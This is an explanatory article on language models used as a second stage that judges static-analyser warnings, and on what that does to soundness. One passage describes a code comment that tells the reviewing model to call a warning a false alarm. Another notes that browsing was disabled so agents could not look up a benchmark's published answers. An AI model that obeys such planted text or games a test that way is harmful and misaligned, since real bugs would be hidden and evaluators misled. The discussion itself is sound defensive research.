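# Language models as a second stage that judges the warnings of an unmodified static analyser

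## Static analysers, false alarms and the model that reviews them

A static analyser is a program that examines other programs without running them and issues a warning for each possible error it finds. Well-known examples are Infer (from Meta), CodeQL (from GitHub) and Semgrep. Software companies run analysers over their code, often at every change, to catch crashes and security holes early, but many of the warnings are wrong. Since 2023, researchers have tried having a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, read the code and judge whether each reported error is real.

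The analyser converts source code into structures that it can search, such as a graph of the order in which statements may run and a graph of which values depend on which others. CodeQL and Semgrep, two of the tools that *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares, store these structures in a form that can be queried, and each type of error has its own query. For a security error, the query usually looks for a route from a source, where untrusted data enters the program (for instance, a field in a web request), to a sink, where that data could do harm (for instance, a call that runs a system command). The route that the analyser reports is called the value flow.

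### Why analysers report errors that cannot happen

Any sizeable program has more possible executions than a tool could follow one by one, so analysers approximate. A cautious analyser over-approximates, which means it reasons about a set of behaviours that contains everything the program can do and, unavoidably, some things it cannot. If nothing in this larger set goes wrong, nothing in the program does. If something in the set does go wrong, the analyser issues a warning, which may be a false alarm because the program may be incapable of that behaviour. Analysers accept these false alarms because over-approximation makes them sound, meaning that they miss no error of their stated class under their stated assumptions.

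*Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes UBITect, an analyser that looks for variables that code uses before giving them a value. One Linux kernel function calls the C library routine `sscanf` to read four numbers from text. The routine returns the number of items it filled, and the function uses the numbers only if that count is at least four. On that branch, all four must have values. But UBITect's first stage does not distinguish between branches, so it records that `sscanf` "may" fill the variables and issues a warning. This stage produces about 140,000 warnings over the whole kernel, the vast majority of them false.

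More precise methods do not scale to the kernel, which leaves only imprecise analysis for code of that size. UBITect's second stage uses symbolic execution, which follows each path through the code together with the conditions for taking it. In the `sscanf` case, it has to work out the count that `sscanf` returns, which depends on two loops with no fixed limit, so the number of paths explodes. UBITect allows each case ten minutes and two gigabytes of memory, and roughly 40% of the warnings, including the `sscanf` one, run out of one or the other.

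### One false alarm in full

OWASP, a foundation concerned with software security, maintains a benchmark for tools of this kind. Version 1.2 consists of 2,740 small Java web programs, of which 1,415 contain a vulnerability and 1,325 only look as if they do. Test 171 is about command injection, an attack in which a user's input ends up inside a command that the server runs, so that the user can add commands of their own. Stripped down, with simpler names, the program does this:

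```
input = decode(request.getHeader("..."));   // source
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");                 // fixed text
map.put("keyB", input);                     // untrusted text
bar = map.get("keyA");
exec("echo " + bar);                        // sink
```

The first line takes text from the web request, which an attacker controls. The program then uses a map, which stores each value under a key, to hold a harmless constant under `keyA` and the attacker's text under `keyB`. It reads back the constant from `keyA` and builds the command from it, so the server runs `echo a_Value` whatever the attacker sends.

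CodeQL and Semgrep both still warn of command injection. Xiong and Zhang trace the error to the map. Neither tool tracks which key holds which value, so once untrusted data goes into the map, they treat whatever comes out as untrusted. Changing `keyA` to `keyB` in the fourth line would make the program vulnerable, and an analysis that ignores keys could not tell the two versions apart, although a person could by reading the five lines.

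OWASP counts warnings on such tests as false alarms because no attacker can exploit them, and the published results of ZAP, a scanner that attacks running web applications, list test 171 as "Not Vulnerable". Some vendors disagree with this policy and think an analyser should report a command built by joining strings even when the current data is safe. OWASP concedes that the weakness is there. Whether such a warning is false therefore depends on whether it is about bad style or an attack that can succeed.

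### Real bugs, false alarms and how studies count them

The second reading is the relevant one for a stage that discards warnings. A warning is a real bug if the reported error can occur in some execution of the program, and a false alarm otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by writing the error as a pair (*t*, *φ*), where *t* is the sink and *φ* is a condition on the program's state there. The warning is a real bug if at least one execution reaches *t* in a state that satisfies *φ*. In test 171, *t* is the call to `exec`, and *φ* holds when the command contains text from the user.

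One execution that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, but calling a warning a false alarm is a claim about every possible execution. Discarding a real bug is also a worse mistake than keeping a false alarm, because the bug disappears from view, whereas the false alarm wastes someone's time. Researchers cannot check every execution either, so they label warnings according to what a benchmark's makers built in or what human reviewers concluded. In one of Xiong and Zhang's experiments, two raters labelled 50 warnings and agreed on 43 before discussing the rest.

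Two numbers describe how well a second stage does:

- bug retention = real bugs kept ÷ all real bugs among the warnings
- false-alarm removal = false alarms discarded ÷ all false alarms among the warnings

A second stage can score 100% on bug retention by keeping every warning, or 100% on false-alarm removal by discarding every warning, but it then scores 0% on the other measure, so neither number means much alone. Bug retention also leaves out bugs that the analyser never reported, so a program can still contain bugs even if the second stage keeps every real one it receives.

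Most papers use different terms, and "false positive rate" can mislead because it has two meanings. OWASP uses it for the share of harmless programs on which a tool warns, while developers more often use it for the share of warnings that are false. On the OWASP tests, CodeQL warns about 904 of the 1,325 harmless programs, so its false positive rate is 68.2% under the first definition, but it is only 39.7% under the second.

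The terms become more confusing once a model judges the warnings, because some researchers treat false alarms as the "positive" class, the thing the model has to find. A "false positive" is then a real bug that the model dismissed. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, admit in a footnote that they use the term in both senses. Xiong and Zhang switch conventions between experiments. In a study at Tencent, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) use FPR for "false positive reduction", so a high value is good.

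| Study | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | false positive rate | share of harmless programs on which the tool warns |
| Deshapriya and colleagues | false positive, said of the model | real bug discarded |
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP tests | FPR after filtering | share of harmless programs still flagged |
| Xiong and Zhang, real projects | recall | false-alarm removal |
| Du and colleagues | recall | bug retention |
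| Du and colleagues | FPR_R | false-alarm removal |

The results below are reported as bug retention and false-alarm removal, whatever terms the original studies used, because the meaning of these two terms doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive.

### What false alarms cost at Tencent

Du and colleagues also describe the work that false alarms cause at Tencent, which built its own analyser, BkCheck, to scan each change that developers submit. A developer reads every warning. If the developer judges a warning to be a false alarm, a second reviewer checks it, so that no real bug is dismissed on one person's judgement. Each review takes about ten minutes, so a warning takes ten to twenty minutes of human work. These times are rough estimates from interviews with five employees.

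The data come from the company's advertising business between September 2024 and June 2025 and cover three common errors: use of a null pointer, access outside the bounds of an array, and division by zero. After cleaning, 433 warnings remained, of which 328 (76%) were false alarms. The cleaning had removed many other false alarms whose surrounding code was missing or incomplete. Including those raises the share above 90%. At twenty minutes each, the 328 false alarms would take about 109 hours to review. Under the two-round rule, a false alarm takes about twice as long to deal with as a real bug.

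The company accepts this because it would rather read too many warnings than miss a bug, and its analyser reflects that preference. The proportion of false alarms varies with the tool and the code. Mohajer, Aleithan and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT for Static Analysis*, checked 552 Infer warnings from ten open-source Java projects by hand and found 284 false, about half. Xiong and Zhang found 31 false alarms in a sample of 50 CodeQL warnings. Tencent's figure is fairly high, but analysers whose warnings are mostly right seem to be uncommon.

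### From ranking warnings to judging them

Attempts to deal with false alarms after the analyser has finished are more than twenty years old. The early ones sorted warnings without removing any, so a badly ranked bug stayed in the list, an advantage that later work gave up. Kremenek and Engler (2003), in *Z-Ranking*, used statistics to move likely false alarms down the list. A year later, Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues (2004), in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking*, observed that false alarms cluster, because a coding habit that causes one will cause others in the same file. Their method reordered the list each time a person marked a warning as true or false, and it cut the false alarms that people met during inspection by a factor of two to eight compared with a random order. From the analyser, it needed only the output, as the language-model designs do. Raghothaman, Kulkarni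 and colleagues (2018), in *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference*, also learned from a user's answers, but they derived their probabilities from the analyser's own rules, which ties the method to that tool.

Later approaches trained classifiers on warnings that people had already labelled, with mixed results. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) traced the strong results of one set of hand-designed features, the "Golden Features", to duplicated data and to leakage, meaning that information about the answers had reached the classifier. Classifiers also transfer poorly to new data. Du and colleagues ran four existing models on Tencent's warnings without retraining them. The most accurate, LineVul, scored 76% by calling every warning a false alarm, so its bug retention was zero.

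*Learning to Reduce False Positives in Analytic Bug Detectors*, by Kharkar and colleagues (2022), falls between the two periods. Besides training models for the task, they tried GPT-C, a code-completion model, without task-specific training, and it raised the precision of Infer's null-pointer warnings by 17.5%. Deshapriya and colleagues point out that bug retention fell to 83.7%, so the model discarded about one real bug in six along with the false alarms.

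Trials with ChatGPT began in 2023. That August, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) presented LLift, which gave GPT-4 the kernel warnings that UBITect had run out of time or memory to settle. LLift reported 26 of nearly 1,000 such cases as bugs, and its developers judged 13 of them real. The 2023 version of the paper describes all 13 as confirmed with the Linux community, but the journal version of April 2024 gives four confirmations. Mohajer and colleagues set up the task in its simplest form in a paper published in July 2024. They told ChatGPT that an external analyser had produced warnings, some of them false, and asked it to assess them. They gave it only the warning and the method that contained it, because models at the time accepted little more text than that.

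Later systems mostly changed the model's input. LLM4SA, by Wen and colleagues, added code from the functions around the warning. *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLM4FPM, which selected individual lines across several files. Flynn and Klieber proposed letting the model answer "uncertain" as well as true or false, an option many later designs lack.

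In 2025 and 2026 the reviewer became an agent, a model that works in a loop and can open files and run searches before it answers. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses one agent to decide whether a warning is real before the system tries to repair the code, and this agent rejected 30.4% of the warnings it reviewed. Xiong and Zhang tested three general-purpose coding agents, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, on the same task. The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues instead gives the model less freedom by returning the final decision to an analyser.

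In the basic two-stage design, the static analyser runs unmodified and produces a list of warnings. A language model, called the adjudicator, then receives each warning with its context (the supplied code and analysis facts) and returns a verdict of real, false alarm or undecided. The system discards only the warnings judged to be false alarms and keeps the rest for a person to read.

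## How the two stages are joined

The analyser writes its warnings to a file, as it would for a human reader, and the second stage reads them once the analyser has finished. OWASP test 171 is short enough to follow through every step. In it, the program stores an attacker's text in a map but reads back a constant.

### One warning, step by step

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) first runs CodeQL with the standard pack of security queries, untuned. On test 171, for example, CodeQL warns of command injection. The paper's own system, also called ZeroFalse, starts when CodeQL has finished.

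CodeQL can export its warnings in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, which stores each warning as a set of named fields in a text file. OASIS, the standards body responsible for SARIF, designed it because developers often combine the results of several tools, which is difficult when each tool has its own format. Version 2.1.0 dates from March 2020, and OASIS (2023) later issued corrections. Real records are deeply nested. Cut down to the main fields, and with line numbers from the five-line version of the program, the record for test 171 would look roughly like this:

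```
{
  "ruleId": "java/command-line-injection",
  "message": "This command line depends on a user-provided value.",
  "location": "Test171.java, line 5",
  "codeFlow": [
    "line 1: getHeader(...) : String",
    "line 1: decode(...) : String",
    "line 3: input : String",
    "line 4: get(...) : String",
    "line 5: ... + ..."
  ],
  "fingerprint": "7c1e...:1"
}
```

The `codeFlow` field lists the steps of the value flow, each with an expression and its type. The error is between lines 3 and 4, where the flow enters the map under one key and leaves it under another, but the record doesn't include either key. CodeQL computes the fingerprint from the code around the warning, and a later program can use it to match a verdict to its warning. GitHub's *About SARIF output* notes that CodeQL fills in the value flow only for queries that look for paths. A warning from any other query gives the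 second stage little more than a location and a message.

A converter then puts the warnings into one layout, since analysers differ in which SARIF fields they fill and some use formats of their own. *Automatically Inspecting Thousands of Static Bug Warnings with Large Language Model* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM4SA, a system that does this for three C and C++ analysers: Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer. ZeroFalse keeps the message, the location, the value flow and the type of weakness. It identifies the type by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws in which command injection is CWE-78.

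Next, a retriever collects the context. For test 171, the context could be the whole program, but in a large project the relevant code may lie in several files. The systems below differ mostly in this step.

The model then returns its verdict in a fixed format, because the next step is an ordinary program that has to read it. For test 171 a correct verdict might be:

```
{
  "fingerprint": "7c1e...:1",
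  "verdict": "false alarm",
  "confidence": "high",
  "reason": "The command uses the value under keyA, a constant.
             The program never reads keyB, which holds the input."
}
```

Systems enforce the format in different ways. LLM4SA has the model end its answer with one of three labels: real bug, false alarm or unknown. ZeroFalse checks the answer against a list of permitted fields. One field is a confidence level, which should be high when the evidence is explicit and low when key facts are missing. The model chooses this level itself, so it isn't a measured probability. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes BugLens, which lets the model reason in free text and then has it summarise its answer in a structured form.

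Finally, a fixed rule acts on the verdict. In the basic design, it discards only the warnings that the model judges to be false alarms. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, some systems ask more than once and take the most common answer. LLM4FPM asks five times, and Du and colleagues ran every query three times at Tencent. The rule also has to cover undecided and malformed answers. Keeping those warnings is the cautious choice, but evaluations don't always score them as kept. *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM*, the paper on LLM4FPM, counts "unknown" as a missed bug if the warning was real and as a kept false alarm if it wasn't.

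ZeroFalse also stores every prompt and answer, so a developer can later find out why a warning disappeared.

### Three levels of "unmodified"

"Unmodified" can refer to an analyser's engine, its rules or its output, and a design may change one of these but not another.

| Level | What stays the same | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | The analyser's own program files | The installed files are identical to those of the release the team would use without a second stage |
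| Rules | Queries, lists of sources and sinks, descriptions of libraries, settings | A comparison of these files before and after adding the second stage shows no difference |
| Output | Every warning, with all its fields | After someone deletes the second stage and everything it wrote, the original report is there exactly, without a new run |

The rules don't have to be the ones that came with the analyser. For one of the BugLens experiments, Li and colleagues wrote their own CodeQL analysis to look for out-of-bounds memory access in kernel drivers. Its rules still count as unmodified because BugLens doesn't change the analysis afterwards. IRIS leaves CodeQL's engine unmodified but not its rules, because it uses a model to specify what CodeQL should treat as sources and sinks.

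The output test is the strictest. A pipeline that overwrites the report with a shorter one fails it, even if the engine and the rules are unchanged, because the discarded warnings are lost. The test also detects most changes to the engine or the rules, provided that "original" means the report of an analyser that never had a second stage.

The simplest way to pass the test is to write the verdicts to a separate file. Another is to use SARIF's "suppressions", notes that hide a warning without removing it. In a copy of the format's definition on Hugging Face, a suppression has a kind (`inSource` or `external`), a review state and a written justification. If the second stage adds only external suppressions, deleting them restores the report. In-source suppressions are markings in the analysed program's code, such as comments. A second stage that inserted them would change what the analyser reports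 on its next run, so it would fail the test even though the analyser itself was unmodified.

These conditions apply only to the first stage, so the second stage can contain analysis tools, as it does in several of the systems below. Because such systems need only warnings and source code, they can work with analysers they were not designed for. Du and colleagues used two such systems to judge warnings from Tencent's BkCheck, which scans code without compiling it. They could not use IRIS because it depends on CodeQL, which needs a project that compiles.

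### How much code to show

A developer who checks a warning usually reads the function it points to, the functions that call it and the functions it calls. LLM4SA imitates this by following the program's dependencies from the warning to the related functions and giving the model their full text. It includes worked examples in the prompt and has the model explain what the code does before choosing a label.

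One of Wen and colleagues' examples comes from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Simplified, the code is:

```
acl_read_cb(size, priv):
    buf = priv
    if (size > 0):
        buf->flag += size      // warning: buf may be null

bluetooth_status_cb(status):
    ...
    acl_read_cb(0, NULL)
```

Cppcheck warns that `buf` may be a null pointer, which refers to nothing and usually crashes the program when used. But the call that passes a null pointer also passes a size of zero, so the program skips the line that uses `buf`. The model needs the code of both the caller and the function it calls to detect this.

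The language model doesn't need all the code from both functions. The second function chooses between ten cases, and only one of them contains the call. LLM4SA sends the other nine as well, and Chen and colleagues, who developed LLM4FPM, argue that such irrelevant code causes models to make mistakes.

A whole function can also lack information the model needs to judge a warning. In a program from Juliet, a collection of small C and C++ tests with known answers, a loop writes 100 bytes into a buffer. A global constant determines whether the buffer holds 50 or 100 bytes. The constant is in another file, which Cppcheck's report doesn't mention, so a model given only the function can't tell whether the warning is real.

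The text also includes comments, which may affect the verdict. RIOT, another small operating system, contains a deliberate division by zero, with a comment explaining that it is there to trigger the error handler. Wen and colleagues consider the warning easy to dismiss. But the division does happen, so under a strict definition the warning reports a real bug, and the comment would lead the model to discard it.

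LLM4FPM tries to fix both problems by selecting individual lines from several files. It uses slicing, which finds the statements that can affect a chosen point in a program. First, the tool Joern builds a graph of the code's structure, the order of its statements and the dependencies between them. The slicer starts at the warning's line and column, follows the dependencies backwards and collects every statement it reaches. It then maps these statements back to their original lines, so the line numbers in the warning still match.

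Joern's graph lacks some of the necessary connections. In a 17-line example, slicing on it returns three lines and misses the call that supplies an argument, an earlier assignment and the variables' declarations. LLM4FPM therefore adds three kinds of connection:

- from a call to the function it calls, and from each argument to the matching parameter
- from a branching statement to its branches, and from a block to the blocks inside it
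- from a variable's declaration to each place that uses it

To choose which files to slice, LLM4FPM builds a second graph once per project, in which file A points to file B if A calls a function or uses a variable that B defines. For each warning, it follows the arrows from the files in the report and passes every file it reaches to the slicer, so it doesn't have to slice the whole project each time.

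In a second Juliet program, a function writes to position `data` of a ten-element array after checking only that `data` isn't negative. The function looks unsafe on its own, but the slice traces `data` back through a chain of five files to where the program sets it to 7, which is within the array.

The prompt depends on the type of error. For a buffer overflow, the model must examine the surrounding code, the function calls and their arguments, the conditions, and the array's size and index before it gives a verdict.

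The accuracy of a slice depends on the graph it is computed from. Joern doesn't expand macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler replaces with code, so it misses anything inside them. It also fails on some files with many `#ifdef` directives, which include or exclude code depending on the configuration, and the slicer then uses the whole function instead. In an OpenSSL example, the slicer missed a function that the program calls through a pointer, and the model judged a false alarm to be real. The model could also dismiss a real bug if the missing line is the one that makes the code unsafe. Unlike an obviously incomplete excerpt, a slice contains few signs that code is missing.

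Slicing doesn't always make the input short. Some slices from real projects were hundreds or even thousands of lines long. Still, when Chen and colleagues removed the slicer and sent whole files, 40 Juliet warnings no longer fitted into the model's input.

### Using the analyser's own route

ZeroFalse builds its context around the value flow in the SARIF record. If two consecutive steps are in the same method, it adds the lines between them. If the flow crosses into another method, it adds the method's signature, the call, and the arguments and return values that carry the data. On test 171, it would add line 2, which stores the constant under `keyA`, because that line lies between the steps on lines 1 and 3. The model would then have all five lines, which show that the keys differ.

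The model also receives the route, with CodeQL's label at each step. Iranmanesh and colleagues read these labels as signs of where untrusted data enters and where something may make it harmless. They describe a step labelled `decode(...)`, for example, as a potential mitigation. But decoding a web address does not protect a database query and can bring back dangerous characters, so the label alone is weak evidence.

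ZeroFalse tries to prevent such misreadings with a rubric of ten to twenty rules for each type of weakness. The rules list risky patterns, harmless patterns, and operations that people often mistake for sanitisers, which make untrusted data safe. For trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, the rubric focuses on whether the code checks who the user is and what they may do.

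The complete prompt has five parts:

1. the model's role and the required output format
2. limits on the evidence, including a ban on speculation
3. the rubric
4. a short checklist for reading the evidence
5. the exact fields of the answer

The second part also tells the model to ignore any instructions inside the code, because someone could write a comment telling the model to call the warning a false alarm. This reduces the risk, but the model may still follow such a comment.

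ZeroFalse fills in the template mechanically, so the same SARIF record always produces the same prompt, but the model cannot request more code. If the deciding fact is in a configuration file, or in a method that the analyser's route skips, the model has to judge without it. The rubrics can also mislead the model if a project has its own sanitiser that no rule describes.

### Breaking the question into smaller ones

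More context doesn't help if the model misreads it. When Li and colleagues asked models directly whether a kernel warning was a bug, the models often concluded that the code was safe because it contained some check on the data. Their example of a misleading check is a function that limits a number to the size of an array only when a certain setting is on, and otherwise leaves the number unchanged.

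BugLens therefore postpones the question of whether checks work. It first tells the model to assume that an attacker can give the suspicious value any content and that no check stands in the way. The model then considers what could go wrong. If the worst outcome is harmless, BugLens drops the warning at this point. The kernel's clock counter, for instance, overflows by design, and the code that compares times allows for it. If the value could corrupt memory or crash the system, the warning goes on to a second part with four steps:

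1. Find the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation.
2. Trace the value backwards and list the code that might restrict it.
3. Work out what each restriction does, and when.
4. Combine the results and decide whether the error can still occur.

Li and colleagues illustrate the steps with a value `x` that passes through a function called `check_x` and then reaches an operation `op(x)`. The program reaches the operation only if `x` is at most 100 and `other_config` is not `SKIP`. Inside `check_x`, there are four possible paths:

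| `other_config` | `config` | What `check_x` ensures |
|---|---|---|
| `SKIP` | any | nothing |
| not `SKIP` | 1 | `x` is between 0 and 100 |
| not `SKIP` | 2 | `x` is greater than 0 |
| not `SKIP` | anything else | nothing |

Step 1 rules out the first row. The value of `config` is unknown, so the last row remains possible and `check_x` can't be relied on. `x` can therefore take any value up to 100, including negative ones. (The paper gives the final range as above 100, which contradicts its first step.) Whether the warning is real depends on what `op` does with a negative number.

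The prompts also explain the difference between stopping the program on a bad value and replacing that value, which the model often gets wrong. Suppose `u = v + 1`. If the program stops whenever `u` is negative, then `v` must be at least −1 in any execution that continues, so the check on `u` also limits `v`. If the program instead replaces `u` with a number between 0 and 100, `u` is safe but `v` can still be anything. A model that confuses the two may treat `v` as safe and discard a real bug.

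During the analysis, the model can request the definitions of functions, variables and data structures. However, BugLens assumes the analyser has traced the value flow correctly and doesn't have the model verify it. If the analyser is wrong about how the data moves, BugLens can keep a false alarm. Li and colleagues give this explanation for five of the ten false alarms it failed to remove.

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM4PFA, which uses the model only to produce the pieces of a logical formula, not to judge whether the warning is real. A separate program, the constraint solver Z3, then checks whether the formula can be true by searching for values that satisfy all its conditions at once.

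LLM4PFA goes through the functions between source and sink one at a time. In each, it uses the order of the statements to collect two groups of conditions. The program must satisfy every condition *c* that encloses the target line, and it must avoid every condition *d* that would make it return or jump away early. The program can reach the target only if

*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*d*₁ ∧ ¬*d*₂ ∧ …

holds, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The model's first task is to work out which values the variables in these conditions can have, given the state that would cause the error. If a condition depends on another function's result, the model can fetch that function and any it calls in turn, for at most five rounds. Its second task is to translate everything into a script for Z3. If the script fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to three attempts to repair it.

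In one Linux example, CodeQL warns that a pointer called `tun_info` may be null when the program uses it. The important conditions come down to three:

- `tun_info` is null (the state that would cause the error)
- if `connected` and `md` are both true, `tun_info` is not null
- `connected` and `md` are both true (necessary to reach the line)

No values satisfy all three, so the warning is a false alarm. LLM4PFA stops as soon as it finds such a contradiction in any function on the route.

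Z3's answer is reliable for the formula it receives, but the formula may not describe the program. In one case LLM4PFA extracted the conditions incorrectly and so discarded a real kernel bug. A simpler variant, which gave Z3 all the conditions at once, kept the same bug only because Z3 failed to solve the script and the variant kept warnings when Z3 failed.

LLM4PFA also applies a narrower criterion than the other systems do. It removes a warning only if the program can't follow the reported path. In test 171, the program always runs from the first line to the last, and the warning is false because of what the map returns. The path has no conditions that could contradict each other, so LLM4PFA's procedure would provide no basis for removing the warning.

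### Letting the model search for itself

An agent begins with very little prepared context. Xiong and Zhang gave their agents the warning, access to the code and an instruction to check whether the warning described a real vulnerability. The agents chose which files to open. Xiong and Zhang turned off web browsing where they could, because an agent might otherwise have looked up the benchmark's published answers.

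In 256 OWASP cases, SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, recognised a false alarm that the same model had missed when it answered from a single prompt. The agent took a median of 11 steps in these cases. In about half of them, it opened at least one file besides the test program, usually a helper class or a configuration file.

Test 1022 is typical. The program reads an encryption method from its settings and falls back on a weak one if the setting is missing. The model, given a single prompt, found the weak method in the code and judged the warning to be real. The agent opened the settings file, found a stronger method there, and judged the warning to be false. That verdict is correct for the benchmark, but in a real project it would become wrong if someone changed the settings.

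Agents can also run small calculations. In test 105, untrusted text reaches a database query only if (7 × 18) + 106 is 200 or less. The agent computed the sum with a line of Python, got 232 and concluded that the program never takes the dangerous branch. In four cases it tried to write and run a short Java program to test its reading of the code, but the compiler wasn't available.

An agent's oversights depend on where it looks and when it stops. In the failed runs on weak cryptography, the agents noticed that the program prints error details to the web page. They counted this as confirmation of the warning, although it is a different weakness, and kept the false alarm. Xiong and Zhang saw the same mistake with DeepSeek Chat, which began to search for any possible flaw once it could explore the code. Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and discard a real bug because they assume a protection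 that isn't there.

The freedom to open other files seems to matter most. When Xiong and Zhang took this ability away from SWE-agent on warnings from C and C++ projects, it answered "unknown" on 26 warnings it had previously judged correctly. One of them concerned a multiplication that might overflow, and the agent needed a separate header file to learn how large the numbers could be. Yet when they gave the plain model the same files the agent had opened, it removed no more false alarms than without them. Xiong and Zhang conclude that the agent's advantage comes from gathering evidence and reasoning about it step by step.

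## Which of the analyser's guarantees survive

Adding a second stage does not change the analyser, so if the analyser is sound, its report still contains a warning for every error of its class. But developers now read only the warnings left after the adjudicator has finished, and the analyser's soundness does not guarantee that this shorter list covers every such error.

A little set notation makes the point exact. Let *B* be the set of errors of the stated class that can occur in the program, and *W* the set of errors that the analyser warns about. A sound analyser guarantees that *B* ⊆ *W*, meaning that every error in *B* is also in *W*. The second stage discards some of the warnings, *D*, and passes on the rest, written *W* \ *D*. A real bug reaches the reader only if it isn't in *D*, so

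*B* ⊆ *W* \ *D* if and only if *B* ∩ *D* = ∅.

The shorter list is complete only if none of the discarded warnings was real. The analyser cannot ensure this, because the adjudicator alone chooses which warnings to discard.

The two stages together can still be sound if every dismissal is correct. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, state this condition for their own analyser, which looks for runtime errors in C programs and has checked Airbus flight software. They write that proving every warning false completes the proof that the program has no such errors. They also warn that people make mistakes when they attempt this by hand, partly because false alarms can depend on one another.

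Because of such dependence, one wrong dismissal can hide more than one error. C does not define what a program does after it reads beyond the end of an array, so after warning about such a read, Astrée continues only with the executions in which it doesn't happen. Suppose `a` and `b` both have ten elements:

```
x = a[i];     // warning: i may be outside 0 to 9
b[i] = x;     // no warning
```

From the second line on, Astrée assumes that `i` is between 0 and 9, so the write to `b` looks safe. Strictly, *B* therefore contains only errors that can come first in some execution. If the adjudicator wrongly discards the warning on the first line, the list has no warning for the second line, where the program may overwrite other memory. If the error on the first line is certain to occur, Astrée stops analysing that case, so the code that follows may have no warnings. Discarding a false alarm does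 not hide later errors in this way, because Astrée's assumption is then correct.

### Confirming a bug and dismissing a warning

Confirming a warning takes one bad execution, while dismissing it is a claim about all of them. Kästner and colleagues have an example that shows how far apart these two tasks can be:

```
if (i < 0)
    i = -i;     // warning: possible overflow
```

A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating `i` overflows only for the lowest value, because its positive counterpart doesn't fit in that range. If `i` can have that value, a reviewer who names it has confirmed the warning, and anyone can check by running the program. A reviewer who tried all the other 4,294,967,295 values would see no overflow, but would still be wrong to dismiss the warning.

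A dismissal therefore needs an argument that covers every case, and running the program can refute such an argument but rarely confirm it. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software: "Testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors".

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) separates bug finding from reasoning about whether any bugs remain. It cites Linux kernel maintainers, who saw AI-generated bug reports rise in about two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Enough of these were correct that the kernel needed more maintainers to handle them. This is good evidence that models can find bugs but weak evidence that they can dismiss warnings. A model looking for bugs can ignore any code it doesn't understand and still produce useful reports. When an adjudicator finds no way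 to trigger an error, that result is informative but justifies only a verdict of "undecided".

Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, writes in his lecture slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A verifier is sound if every program it reports as free of errors is free of them. Such a verifier never misses a bug, which is what completeness means for a bug finder. An adjudicator acts as a verifier each time it returns "false alarm", so the shorter list of warnings keeps the analyser's guarantee only if the adjudicator is sound. Language models are not guaranteed to be sound, which is why Li and colleagues leave dismissals to a sound analyser in their 2026 system, Evident.

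### From a guarantee to a rate

What a model can offer is a rate. If the analyser reports a share *a* of the program's real bugs, and the adjudicator keeps a share *r* of those, the reader receives

*a* × *r*

of them. Take a program with 100 real bugs and an analyser that reports 90. An adjudicator with a bug retention of 95% leaves 85.5 on average, so the analyser has missed 10 and the adjudicator has discarded 4.5.

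The rule doesn't require the two stages' mistakes to be independent, as long as *r* is the retention among bugs that this particular analyser reports. A value of *r* measured elsewhere may not apply. Du and colleagues found that most model-based techniques did best on division by zero and worst on null pointers, so *r* can change with the mix of errors. It can also be far below 95%. In Li and colleagues' test on kernel drivers, adjudicators using GPT-5.5 discarded between 27.5% and 45% of the confirmed bugs. At those rates, between 49 and 66 of the 100 bugs would be left.

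With a sound analyser, *a* is 1 and the reader receives 95 of the 100 bugs. That is more than 85.5, but the adjudicator does more to weaken what the team can conclude. A sound analyser that issues no warnings about division by zero has proved that the program never divides by zero. An empty list from the adjudicator does not prove this, because the model may have dismissed a warning about a real division by zero.

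A high rate of keeping real bugs also gives little assurance that a list is complete. If the adjudicator keeps each real bug with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it keeps all *n* of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below one half at 14 bugs and is about 0.6% at 100. Mistakes are probably not independent, since a model that misjudges a coding pattern may misjudge it wherever it occurs. Complete lists would then be more common than the formula predicts, but an incomplete list would tend to lack several bugs.

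Testing cannot turn the loss rate back into a guarantee either. Du and colleagues' data from Tencent contain 105 real bugs. Even an adjudicator that kept all 105 could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true loss rate of up to 2.8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to keep all of 299 real bugs, and the result would apply only to warnings like those in the test.

Human review didn't provide the universal guarantee either. Kästner and colleagues report that, in the past, developers often fixed only the errors an analyser marked as definite, because checking all the possible ones took too long. How much a team loses by adding an adjudicator therefore depends on how much of the analyser's report it used to check.

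### Discarding, moving down or annotating

A system can discard a warning that the model judges false, move it to the bottom of the list, or leave it in place with a label. Suppose an analyser issues 100 warnings in no useful order, 20 of them real. The model dismisses 60 of the 80 false alarms and one of the real bugs, which leaves 39 warnings undismissed. A developer reads only the first 20 warnings in the list.

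| Policy | What the list preserves | Real bugs in the first twenty, on average | Position of the one misjudged bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | everything | 4 | unchanged |
| Discard | the 39 other warnings | 9.7 | not in the list |
| Move down | every warning, but not the order | 9.7 | between 40 and 100 |
| Annotate | every warning and the order | 4 | unchanged, with the label "false alarm" |

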